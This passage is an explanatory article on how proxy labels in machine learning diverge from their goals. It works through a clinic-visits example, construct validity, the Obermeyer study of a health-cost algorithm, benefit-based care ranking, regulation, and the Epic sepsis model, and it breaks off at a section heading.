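# Proxies in applied machine learning: how a measurable stand-in changes what a system is built to do

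## What a proxy is and why a test score can miss its error

A proxy is a measurable variable that stands in for something harder to measure. Suppose a health service wants a cheap way to pick out people who probably have diabetes, so that it can send them for slower and more expensive tests. It has survey data with demographic and health information on each person, including whether they have been diagnosed with diabetes. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) work through this case in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*. If the service fits a model to predict diagnosis, it is using diagnosis as a proxy for the disease. Among people with diabetes, those with access to health care are more likely to have been diagnosed, so the model will tend to rate uninsured people as healthier than they are.

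The goal is what the people who commission or use a system want to know or achieve. In this case, they want to know which people have diabetes. The proxy is whether a person has been diagnosed. The target variable, or label, is the column of data that a model learns to predict, and here it contains the proxy. The gap is the proxy minus the goal for a given person. If 1 means yes and 0 means no, the gap is 0 for someone with diagnosed diabetes and -1 for someone with undiagnosed diabetes.

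A laboratory test could show who has diabetes, at a price. But many goals, such as health, need, fatigue and poverty, are constructs, qualities that people can only infer from what they observe. A psychologist interested in mathematical ability can write a test first and then collect the scores. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care and found that they mostly started with existing data and worked towards a target variable that seemed close enough to their goal. Health records make this even harder because imperfect measurement affects both the inputs and the outcomes, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) point out in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*.

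"Ground truth" is developers' name for the values they treat as correct when they train or test a model, but the name can mislead. In 2015 Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues published an article on a model that used mobile phone records to predict poverty in Rwanda. The model's target variable was an index built from about 900 subscribers' answers to a few questions about their possessions. At district level, its predictions had a correlation of 0.916 with a national household survey, whose wealth index is also based on questions about possessions. In *AI Operationalism*, the philosopher Mussgnug objects that, throughout, the article describes the model as predicting poverty and hardly discusses how the index relates to poverty. Mussgnug doubts that this is due to carelessness, because a model that predicts "poverty" looks relevant to policy in a way that a model that predicts an asset index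 might not.

In writing on algorithmic discrimination, "proxy" also commonly means an input that gives away a person's race or sex. In the standard example in Tschantz (2022), *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, a lender leaves race out of its data but keeps the zip code, which often reveals it. This kind of proxy is one of the inputs, whereas a proxy for the goal is in the outcome column. To distinguish the two, Tschantz describes a parole board that wants to know which prisoners will reoffend but has data only on which ones courts convicted again. Both kinds can also occur in one case. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, cite the American lawsuit *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which a company required a high-school diploma as a sign of future competence. The diploma had little to do with competence in those jobs, and the requirement discriminated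 against Black employees.

Removing race and its correlates from a model's inputs does not fix an outcome column that measures the wrong thing. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) describes the bias from mismeasured proxies as distinct from other kinds of bias and harder to detect.

### The error that a test set leaves out

Write Y* for the goal, Y for the proxy and f for the model's prediction, all on the same scale. Then for any person

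f − Y* = (f − Y) + (Y − Y*)

The left side is the error that matters to the people who use the system. On the right, f − Y is how far the prediction is from the proxy, and Y − Y* is the gap. Developers usually test a model by holding back part of the data, computing predictions for the people in it and comparing these with the label column, which contains Y. Any score computed this way depends only on f and Y, so it would stay the same whatever the values of Y* were. Such scores include the average error, the percentage correct and the AUROC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

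Collecting more data helps less than one might expect. Take all the people who share the same inputs X, say the same age, test results and address. A model that minimises squared error does best by predicting a single number for all of them, the average of their labels, which statisticians write E[Y|X]. With enough data and a flexible enough model, f approaches that average. Subtract the average goal for the same people and what remains is

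E[Y|X] − E[Y*|X] = E[Y − Y*|X]

which is the average gap among people with those inputs. Sample size does not appear in it.

How much harm this does depends on whether the gap between the proxy and the goal is related to the inputs. If the gap is only random noise that is unrelated to X and averages out to zero, then E[Y − Y*|X] is zero. If the proxy is too high or too low by the same average amount for everyone, all the predictions shift by that amount, which makes them wrong but leaves the ranking of people unchanged. If the gap varies with the inputs, the model learns it along with everything else. Mikhaeil and colleagues prove this for linear regression. As data accumulate, the fitted line converges to the right one if the gap is unrelated to the inputs, but to a wrong one if they are related. In the latter case, the prediction errors also correlate with the inputs, so they affect some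 groups more than others. *Ground(less) Truth*, a 2023 paper on proxy labels, surveys formal models of how such gaps arise.

Suppose a care program has four places for the sickest patients and uses clinic visits as a proxy for illness. Five patients live near a clinic and have one, two, three, four and five medical conditions, respectively. Five others live far away and have the same conditions. The near patients make 10 visits per condition, while the far patients make 7 because each trip is harder for them.

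| Conditions | Visits by the near patient | Visits by the far patient | Gap for the far patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 35 | −15 |
| 4 | 40 | 28 | −12 |
| 3 | 30 | 21 | −9 |
| 2 | 20 | 14 | −6 |
| 1 | 10 | 7 | −3 |

Each condition in the table counts as 10 visits, the number expected if everyone lived nearby, so that illness and visits are on the same scale. Patients who live nearby therefore have no gap.

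Now suppose that a model predicts visits perfectly. Then f − Y is zero for all ten patients, and no test score could be better. The four highest predictions are 50, 40, 35 and 30, so the program admits the near patient with three conditions and turns away the far patient with four, who is predicted to make 28 visits. For that patient, the identity gives 28 − 40 = (28 − 28) + (28 − 40), an error of 12 visits that comes entirely from the gap. The choice of scale is a convention. Counting 8.5 visits per condition would spread the gap over both groups without changing who is admitted.

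A proxy that is merely noisy has a different effect. Suppose distance made no difference and each patient's count was either 3 visits too high or 3 too low, with equal probability. A model trained on many such patients would learn to predict 10 visits per condition and would miss every recorded count by 3. It would score worse than the perfect model but still choose the right four people.

Withholding the address from the original model has a similar effect. Without the distance to the clinic, the model's best prediction from the number of conditions is 8.5 visits per condition, the average of near and far. The typical error (the root mean square) against recorded visits rises from zero to about five visits. Both patients with five conditions and both with four now get places.

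This contradicts the common rule of thumb that an extra input can only help. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that the rule holds when the gap between the proxy and the goal is independent noise, but can fail otherwise. At least in models that are linear in the extra input, leaving it out improves predictions of the goal if, among people who are alike in all the other inputs, it goes with a higher proxy but a lower goal, or the reverse. The same is true if it is unrelated to the goal among those people, as with distance and illness above.

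Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' main example is arrest as a proxy for crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed district, and where people live has little effect on whether they offend. The person in the heavily policed district probably committed fewer offenses to get the same record, and so is less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested again. Adding the district to a model's inputs therefore improves its forecast of arrests but worsens its forecast of crime. The researchers tested this with data on 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county. Because nobody has a record of all the crimes people commit, they had to simulate the offending. Leaving the district out improved the forecast of crime under some of their assumptions and worsened it under others. This shows that an input can improve the forecast of arrests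 while worsening the forecast of crime in realistic data, and that the data alone cannot show whether this has happened.

Dropping inputs is also an unreliable fix. It works in the clinic example because the records include the number of conditions. If the model had last year's visits instead, it would reproduce the effect of distance even without an address as input.

Developers also use test scores to choose the proxy, which makes f − Y small but does not control the gap between Y and the construct. One data scientist whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed wanted to predict complications of diabetes and began with a heart condition. It was hard to predict, so the participant switched to kidney function, which was closely related to biomarkers already among the inputs. That relationship accounted for part of the better score. The project was meant to demonstrate a method, and the participant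 would have worried more about this in a clinical tool. Other participants were also flexible about whether a target variable matched its construct but quite strict about predictive performance, and one used an AUROC of 0.7 as the cutoff for continuing a project.

Cleaner data do not remove the difference between a proxy and what it stands for. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) distinguishes errors in the labels from the difference between flawless labels and what a model's user wants to know. If a clinic corrects miskeyed records and recruits a more balanced sample of patients, it will have an accurate count of visits, but it will still be using visits as a proxy for something else.

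### Construct validity

Evidence about the gap has to come from outside the label column. Psychologists, education researchers and political scientists have long gathered such evidence under the heading of construct validity, which means how far a measurement captures the construct that its users take it to capture. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this tradition to computer scientists, who in their view tend to treat a construct and its measurement as the same thing. One of their cases is the cost of care as a stand-in for the need for care. They distinguish seven kinds of evidence, and the clinic visits can illustrate each:

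- Face validity: the measurements look plausible. Visit counts pass, since sicker people do go to the clinic more.
- Content validity: the measurement covers what belongs to the construct and nothing else. Visit counts fail, since they also reflect how far away people live.
- Convergent validity: the measurements agree with other measures of the same construct whose validity somebody has already established, such as a careful medical examination.
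- Discriminant validity: the measurements correlate with other things only as far as the construct itself does. Visits fall with distance here, and illness does not.
- Predictive validity: the measurements predict related facts that played no part in making them. Near and far patients with equal visits should have similar blood pressure, for instance.
- Hypothesis validity: the measurements bear out substantial claims about the construct, for example that poorer people tend to be in worse health.
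- Consequential validity: the effects of using the measurements are acceptable, including the effects on people whom the resulting decisions leave out.

A good score on held-out data is not on the list. The closest item by name is predictive validity, which Jacobs and Wallach explicitly distinguish from prediction on new samples. The perfect model of clinic visits would predict new patients' visits equally well, but it would still understate the illness of people who live far from the clinic.

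No single check establishes that a proxy is valid, and Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree. Face validity is weak evidence because most bad proxies have it. Convergent validity can mislead if the comparison measure has the same fault as the proxy. COMPAS, a risk score for defendants in American courts, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. It would probably agree well with any other score that also relies on arrests, but that agreement would provide no information about crimes that never led to an arrest or arrests of innocent people.

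Validity differs from reliability, which means that repeating a measurement tends to give the same result if the thing measured has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience whose effectiveness a statistical model rated at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability hardly changes that fast, so the rating was unreliable. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies their framework to language models that grade other models' answers, ties random errors to reliability and systematic errors to validity. These correspond to noise and a predictable gap. Clinic visits in the example are perfectly reliable, because the same patients with the same conditions would make the same number of visits next year.

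More recent work turns these ideas into conditions researchers can check. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), on measuring social concepts from text, calls for evidence that variation in a proxy comes from the construct and not from surface features such as topic, style or length. For experiments, *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) defines a valid proxy as one that can be swapped in without changing the causal question. In two applications at Meta, a proxy-validation tool called *proxymate* (2026) led Meta to reject every candidate proxy, which kept a personalization model trained on biased outcomes out of use.

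### How this differs from Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. In an example from Jacobs and Wallach, many American school districts rated teachers by the change in their students' test scores and used the ratings to allocate resources and even to decide whether teachers kept their jobs. Schools manipulated their scores, and teachers began to teach to the test.

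The clinic example contains no such step. No patient makes an extra visit to win a place in the program, and patients need not know that it exists. The far patients were making 7 visits per condition before anyone thought of predicting visits. Training a model on visits does make them a target in one sense, but it doesn't change how patients behave, so the relation between visits and illness stays the same.

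Keeping a formula secret or attaching no reward to it can discourage gaming, but neither would have helped the patient who lived far away and had four conditions.

A single measure can have both problems. The teacher ratings were consistently lower at schools with more non-white students, poor students, English learners and students in special education. Jacobs and Wallach think it far more likely that the ratings reflected social inequality than that more effective teachers avoided those schools. That inequality would distort the ratings even if no teacher ever taught to the test. If the clinic's patients found out how the program chose its members, those living nearby could most easily add a few visits, and the existing gap would grow.

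## Health care spending as a proxy for health need

Many American health systems run care management programs for patients with complex medical problems. Patients in a program may get a dedicated nurse, extra appointments with a primary care doctor and help coordinating their treatment. These services are expensive, so health systems use commercial software that scores patients to help choose who gets them. By industry estimates from the late 2010s, they applied such software to about 200 million people each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used products and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

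### From benefit to need to spending

Health systems wanted to enroll the patients whom a program would help most. This benefit can't be read from records, because it is the difference between how a patient would fare with the program and without it, and only one of these ever happens. The health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest need for care would benefit most, which reduced the problem to predicting need. But need is an abstract concept that the records didn't measure directly either, so the developers trained their algorithm to predict a patient's total medical spending over the next year.

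The two substitutions can fail independently. A very sick patient may gain little from a care manager, and a patient who needs a lot of care may cost little because they don't receive it.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied how health need relates to spending, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put forward for enrollment patients who scored above the 97th percentile. For those above the 55th percentile, it asked their primary care doctors to consider the program.

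Most such algorithms are proprietary, so outside researchers can usually study only their outputs. In this case, the researchers had the inputs, the scores, the label and the patients' later health, so they could compare the scores with both spending and illness.

### Right about spending, wrong about illness

A score is calibrated across two groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups. The algorithm was nearly calibrated for spending. At the median score, costs over the year averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they averaged $35,541 and $34,059. A check of these figures alone would have shown little sign of racial bias.

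The scores failed the same test when health was the outcome. At the 97th percentile of the scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia, as well as higher cholesterol. Using earlier trials and long-term studies, the researchers calculated that the difference in blood pressure implies a 7.6% difference in mortality, and the difference in blood sugar implies a 30% difference.

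Both results can hold because Black patients generated less spending than equally sick White patients. The difference was $1,801 per year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions and $1,144 among patients with the same specific conditions. The algorithm's average error in predicting spending was small for both groups, but a Black patient typically had to be sicker than a White patient to reach the same level of spending, and therefore the same score.

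Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the lower spending on Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two explanations. Poorer patients may have trouble getting to a clinic, taking time off work or finding child care, and Black patients are more often poor. Race can also affect care more directly, through discrimination or a lack of trust. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, and those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. In Obermeyer and colleagues' sample, Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

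Average scores and spending alone would not have revealed the problem. Black patients in the sample had slightly higher scores than White patients and 12% higher average spending ($8,442 against $7,540), but they had 58% more active chronic conditions (an average of 1.90 against 1.20).

To estimate the effect on the program, the researchers simulated a selection without the disparity by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of patients the hospital automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures the size of the disparity but does not forecast what a better algorithm would achieve, because the simulation uses the conditions that patients turned out to have, which could not have been known in advance.

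### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models to find out how much depended on the label. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (defined as the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. They trained all three in the same way, without race as an input, on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest.

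The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest predictions from each model. The middle columns give these patients' share of total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions in the test data.

| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
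| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the group, from 14.1% to 26.7%, and reduced the group's share of all costs from 16.5% to 12.1%. Each model did best on its own label, but all three did reasonably well on all three outcomes, so a developer who looked only at predictive performance could have defended any of them.

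There are good reasons to predict cost. The program existed partly to save money, and the hospital's contracts with insurers made it bear some of the financial risk of its patients' care, so selecting a group that accounts for about a quarter less spending could be a serious loss. Insurance claims also record costs well. Predicting cost was standard in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms in 2016, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves call the choice reasonable.

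However, a care management program cannot save all of a patient's costs. According to the researchers, these programs mainly prevent crises that would lead to emergency visits and hospital stays, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A program meant to save money should therefore focus on avoidable costs. On these, the model trained on chronic conditions did almost as well as the one trained on total cost (18.2% against 18.7%). The model trained on avoidable cost did better than both and selected a group that was 21.0% Black. So total cost was probably not the best of the three labels, even for a hospital interested only in savings. The experiment does not show how much money any of the models would save, because care managers may be unable to prevent some hospital stays that the data count as avoidable.

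Obermeyer and colleagues did not name the product they studied. *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* (Government Technology, 2019) identifies it as Impact Pro, which Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, sold to hospitals. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." The calibration test supports the claim that the model predicts cost accurately. But Obermeyer and colleagues describe the algorithm's stated goal as predicting complex health needs so that a program can manage them, and accurate cost prediction is not enough to meet that goal.

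### How much doctors corrected

In Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* (2019), UnitedHealth also defended the product by saying that the score was "just one of many data elements" for choosing patients, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient. Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, asked in the same article whether the problem was the tool or how the hospital used it. She noted that the study covered only one medical center and that good practice was to use several kinds of information.

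Patients who enrolled in the hospital's program made up 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of them were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated enrolling the same proportion of patients at each score but picking them at random, which gave a Black share of 18.3%. Doctors' decisions and administrative eligibility rules together therefore raised the share by about one percentage point. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have raised it to 26.9%, and ignoring the original score and enrolling the patients with the most predicted conditions overall would have raised it to 29.2%.

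The enrolled patients were also no sicker overall than other patients with the same scores. They accounted for 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 3.4% under random selection and 6.4% when the researchers picked patients at each score by predicted conditions. Doctors may have looked for patients who seemed likely to respond to the program, and the simulations leave out many human and administrative factors, so this result doesn't necessarily show poor judgment. But the doctors' review did little to correct the ranking, and the hospital prompted them only about patients above the 55th percentile.

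### What vendors changed

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on its own national data covering 3,695,943 people with commercial insurance. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the inputs and the training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

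The researchers measured bias by differences in health at the same score, so some of this improvement follows from including health in the new label. The figure also describes scores in a test and does not show that more patients got help or that their health improved. Still, the change needed neither a new statistical method nor race as an input, and it kept part of the original financial aim.

Even after the manufacturer's cooperation, many of the biased algorithms that Obermeyer and his colleagues had studied were still in use, according to his written testimony to the US Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (Obermeyer, 2024). He added that many developers still described predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". He proposed that public insurance programs pay only for algorithms whose developers are open about what the algorithms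 predict, and that buyers have them tested on independent data, both overall and in protected groups. Obermeyer has an interest in such testing because he co-founded Dandelion Health, which offers it free with charitable funding.

At least one vendor kept cost as the label and focused on the inputs instead. Rode and Leida (2020), in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, tested two models made by their own firm, the actuarial consultancy Milliman. The models predict cost without using past cost as an input, and they make limited use of patients' past procedures. Rode and Leida compared Black and White people on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older Americans, with 135,247 people of similar ages in each group. In the top 3% of scores from one model, Black patients averaged 21.5 chronic conditions and White patients 21.7. The other model also showed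 almost no difference.

Rode and Leida suggest that leaving out past cost helped. That is plausible, since Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that dropping an input can improve predictions of the goal. But there may instead have been little racial gap in the sample for any cost model to learn. Black patients had almost the same number of recorded conditions as White patients, 9.4 against 9.3, and cost about 7% more per month, so these averages don't show the lower spending that caused the problem in the 2019 study. Separating the two explanations would require training models with and without past cost on the same patients.

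A count of recorded conditions is also a proxy. Rode and Leida acknowledge that it misses undiagnosed illness, which may be more common among Black patients. The counts in the 2019 study have the same problem, which could make the disparity there look smaller than it was. The laboratory results are less affected because they do not depend on a doctor recording a diagnosis, although patients still have to visit a clinic to be tested.

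### Ranking patients by expected benefit

Even with a better measure of need, choosing the patients with the greatest need assumes that they will benefit most. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) question this assumption with two examples in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*. A comatose patient on a ventilator is likely to have high costs but cannot gain much from a care manager. Someone who has just started taking insulin may have lower expected costs, but a little help at the right time could prevent a complication.

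The researchers studied a care management program in Washington State for people on Medicaid, the public insurance program for Americans with low incomes. From May to August 2024, all the clinics ranked patients by their predicted risk of an acute visit, meaning an emergency visit or a hospital stay. In September, one group of clinics switched to ranking by predicted benefit, while the others kept ranking by risk. The study covered 9,266 patients, including 4,694 at the clinics that switched. Staff received a ranked list each month without knowing which method had produced it.

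The researchers trained a causal forest on past patients to predict benefit. This method repeatedly divides people by their characteristics to find groups in which taking part in a program is associated with a larger or smaller change in the outcome. For each new patient, the model estimated the number of acute visits with and without the program, and the difference was the predicted benefit. Its inputs included the old risk score, age, sex, race, medications, medical conditions and past visits.

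The researchers compared how acute visits changed over time in the two groups of clinics. Before September, average acute visits in the two groups had been almost identical. After the switch, the clinics that ranked by benefit had an estimated 92.4 fewer acute visits per 1,000 member-months (95% confidence interval 72 to 113), a reduction of about half from the 187.5 expected without the switch. One member-month is one person in the program's population for one month.

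Only 20.4% of the patients in the top third when ranked by risk were also in the top third when ranked by benefit. Two doctors who reviewed the lists found that ranking by benefit favored patients with newer or earlier-stage disease and fewer chronic conditions, but with more missed medications, insurance problems and recent hardships such as losing a reliable source of food. Ranking by risk favored patients with many chronic conditions and many past acute visits.

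If this is right, it also counts against using the number of chronic conditions as a label. A model trained on that label may rank Black and White patients more fairly by need and still enroll patients the program can do little for. The 2019 study could not detect this because it measured how sick patients were, not how much the program would help them.

The evidence for ranking by benefit is weaker than the size of the effect suggests, because the clinics were not randomly assigned. Their managers and Waymark, the company that runs the program, chose which ones would switch, partly based on readiness and whether they had enough past data. The researchers calculated that an unmeasured factor could explain away the result if it were associated with both the choice of clinics and the number of acute visits by a factor of 1.5 each. They consider that a substantial amount of confounding, but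 more capable clinics could plausibly differ by that much.

Only 2,845 patients, or 31%, ever completed a meeting or call with the program. Among them, the estimated reduction was 208.4 visits per 1,000 member-months, which contributes roughly 64 to the average reduction for everyone. The remaining 28 or so would have to come from patients whom the program never engaged. Changing the order in which staff contact people cannot easily explain that, but some other difference between the clinics could. However, there was no significant difference between the clinics among lower-risk patients, whom the program did not try to contact. A clinic-wide change would probably have affected them too.

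All but one of the researchers work for Waymark and hold stock options in it, and the company could profit from the algorithm. Health plans pay Waymark out of the savings from fewer emergency visits and hospital stays.

Acute visits are therefore close to the company's financial goal, but they are only a proxy for patients' health. A patient may stay out of the emergency room because a care manager sorted out a prescription, or because the patient could not get there. Both groups of clinics in the study also considered only the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk, so a patient with low predicted risk but a lot to gain could not be selected under either method. The estimated reduction was smaller for Black patients (64.7 visits) than for White patients (106.1 visits), although the confidence intervals overlap.

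### What regulators changed

Within days of the 2019 study, New York's heads of financial services and health told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. They wrote in a letter dated October 25 that discriminatory results were unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not". Later guidance instead sets out the state's expectations for insurers that use AI to decide whom to insure and at what price, according to the law firm Willkie's *What's in NYDFS guidance on use of AI in insurance* (2024).

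In 2024, the agency that runs Medicare told private insurers in the program to check that an algorithm would not introduce or worsen bias before using it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI adoption in healthcare grows, Senate lawmakers weigh regulation, payment approaches*. Later that year, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a broader rule for health programs that receive federal money. Section 92.210 of the rule (available in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations) bans discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". These include tools that make recommendations about care and disease management, according to the law firm Crowell's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools*.

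Beyond the general ban, the rule requires health care organizations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The duty to identify a tool depends on its inputs, not its label. The algorithm in the 2019 study used age and sex, so the duty would have covered a tool like it. If the developers had removed both inputs, the duty would no longer have applied, even though the tool would still have predicted spending instead of need. The Medicaid model that predicts benefit uses race, which is one of the inputs that trigger the duty.

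Organizations had to comply with these duties by May 1, 2025. Around that time, the American College of Radiology warned that changing priorities and a reorganization at HHS had made the department's enforcement plans less clear. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule that concerned gender identity, but not Section 92.210 (Federal Register, 2026). HHS said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the rule's protections against discrimination based on race, age and disability.

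In July 2026, however, HHS ended liability for disparate impact under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans racial discrimination in federally funded programs. Disparate impact means a practice harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, but only as part of the evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge's *HHS eliminates disparate impact provisions from Title VI regulations* (2026) points out that the change applies only to Title VI, so it does not repeal section 92.210. But the 2024 rule uses enforcement mechanisms from Title VI and other civil rights laws, and it is uncertain whether HHS would now enforce it against an unintended racial disparity. A developer who predicts spending because insurers record it well could easily cause such a disparity.

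## Sepsis alarms trained on what clinicians had already recorded

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals. Antibiotics and intravenous fluids work better the sooner they start. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. But the early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, also occur in many milder illnesses. Many hospitals therefore use software that recalculates every patient's risk several times an hour and alerts staff when it is high.

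A sepsis alarm is meant to warn staff before they suspect sepsis themselves. To train one, developers need to know when sepsis began in past patients. Medical records don't contain that time, because no single test establishes that a patient has sepsis and doctors are often sure only afterwards. The records do show when somebody ordered a blood test or an antibiotic, so developers use those times as a proxy. They differ from the actual onset largely by a number of hours, whereas the proxy in care management mismeasured how ill patients were.

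### Stand-ins for the time of onset

Epic Systems, whose medical record software covers more than half of American patients, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The company used the diagnosis codes on hospital bills to decide which past patients had had sepsis, and it dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, a doctor who helped test the model at the University of Michigan, objects to both choices in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so the codes are a poor guide to who had sepsis. Clinicians also sometimes miss sepsis, and the model learned to predict only the cases they had noticed, at the time they noticed them.

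Researchers more often use Sepsis-3, an international definition from 2016 that a computer can apply to hospital records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, applied it as follows:

- Suspected infection: someone ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid, and the patient received at least two doses of antibiotics, the first between 72 hours before the culture order and 24 hours after it.
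- Organ dysfunction: the patient's score on a standard scale of organ failure worsened by at least two points between 48 hours before the suspected infection and 24 hours after it.
- Onset: the first time the patient met the criteria.

The first of these conditions describes what clinicians did. If clinicians miss a patient's sepsis and order no culture or antibiotics, the patient counts as free of sepsis, and a model that raised an alarm counts as wrong. Early treatment can have the same effect by preventing the organ failure that would have made the patient a case.

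Two other definitions are common in the United States. Medicare uses SEP-1 to judge hospitals' care, and it requires two signs of inflammation throughout the body and one sign of organ dysfunction. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention track sepsis with the Adult Sepsis Event, which requires a culture, sustained antibiotics and organ dysfunction. Dutta and colleagues applied all three definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham health system, which serves Massachusetts and neighboring areas.

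| Definition | Visits with sepsis | Median time from arrival to onset |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 4.1 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 1.7 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 5.8 hours |

The Sepsis-3 definition yields more than twice as many cases as SEP-1. Even researchers who use the same definition can disagree about when sepsis began. Dutta and colleagues dated Sepsis-3 onset from the earliest qualifying culture or antibiotic, whereas Wong, Currey and colleagues dated it from when the patient had met the criteria.

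### What the AUROC measures

Developers and critics of sepsis models both rely on the AUROC, which measures how often a model scores a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it. Suppose two of four hospital patients develop sepsis. Before any doctor orders a test or a drug for sepsis, the highest risk scores of those two patients are 2 and 7. The highest scores of the two patients without sepsis are 4 and 5. Pairing each patient with sepsis with each patient without it gives four pairs. The patient who scored 7 outranks both patients without sepsis and the patient who scored 2 outranks neither, so the model ranks two of the four pairs correctly. Its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

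Doctors then become worried about the two patients with sepsis and order blood cultures and antibiotics. These orders are among the model's inputs, so the two scores rise to 9 and 12. If the test uses each patient's highest score from the whole stay, the model now gets all four pairs right and its AUROC is 1, even though the scores rose only after the doctors had acted.

The AUROC also doesn't show how many alarms are false, because it compares one sick patient with one healthy patient, however rare the illness is. To assess alarms, hospitals set a threshold score for alerts and look at sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that trigger an alert, and positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct.

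### The first large outside test

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63. They identified sepsis by a combination of the federal surveillance criteria and diagnosis codes backed by clinical signs, and found it in 2,552 hospitalizations, or 7%.

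With alerts at a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalizations but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. About 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis. Most of the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged had received timely antibiotics anyway. Only 183 had not, which is about one for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert.

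Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and that each hospital has to tune the model for its own staff. But the threshold of six was within Epic's recommended range of five to eight, and the Michigan hospital used it for its real alerts. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

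According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company also said that the model was meant to find harder-to-recognize patients whom staff might otherwise miss, and that it would probably have found the 183. A hospital would want an alarm to serve that purpose, but the purpose implies a stricter test than the one Wong, Otles and colleagues used, because their AUROC included predictions made after clinicians had begun to act but before the patient met the formal criteria.

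### Counting only the predictions before the first order

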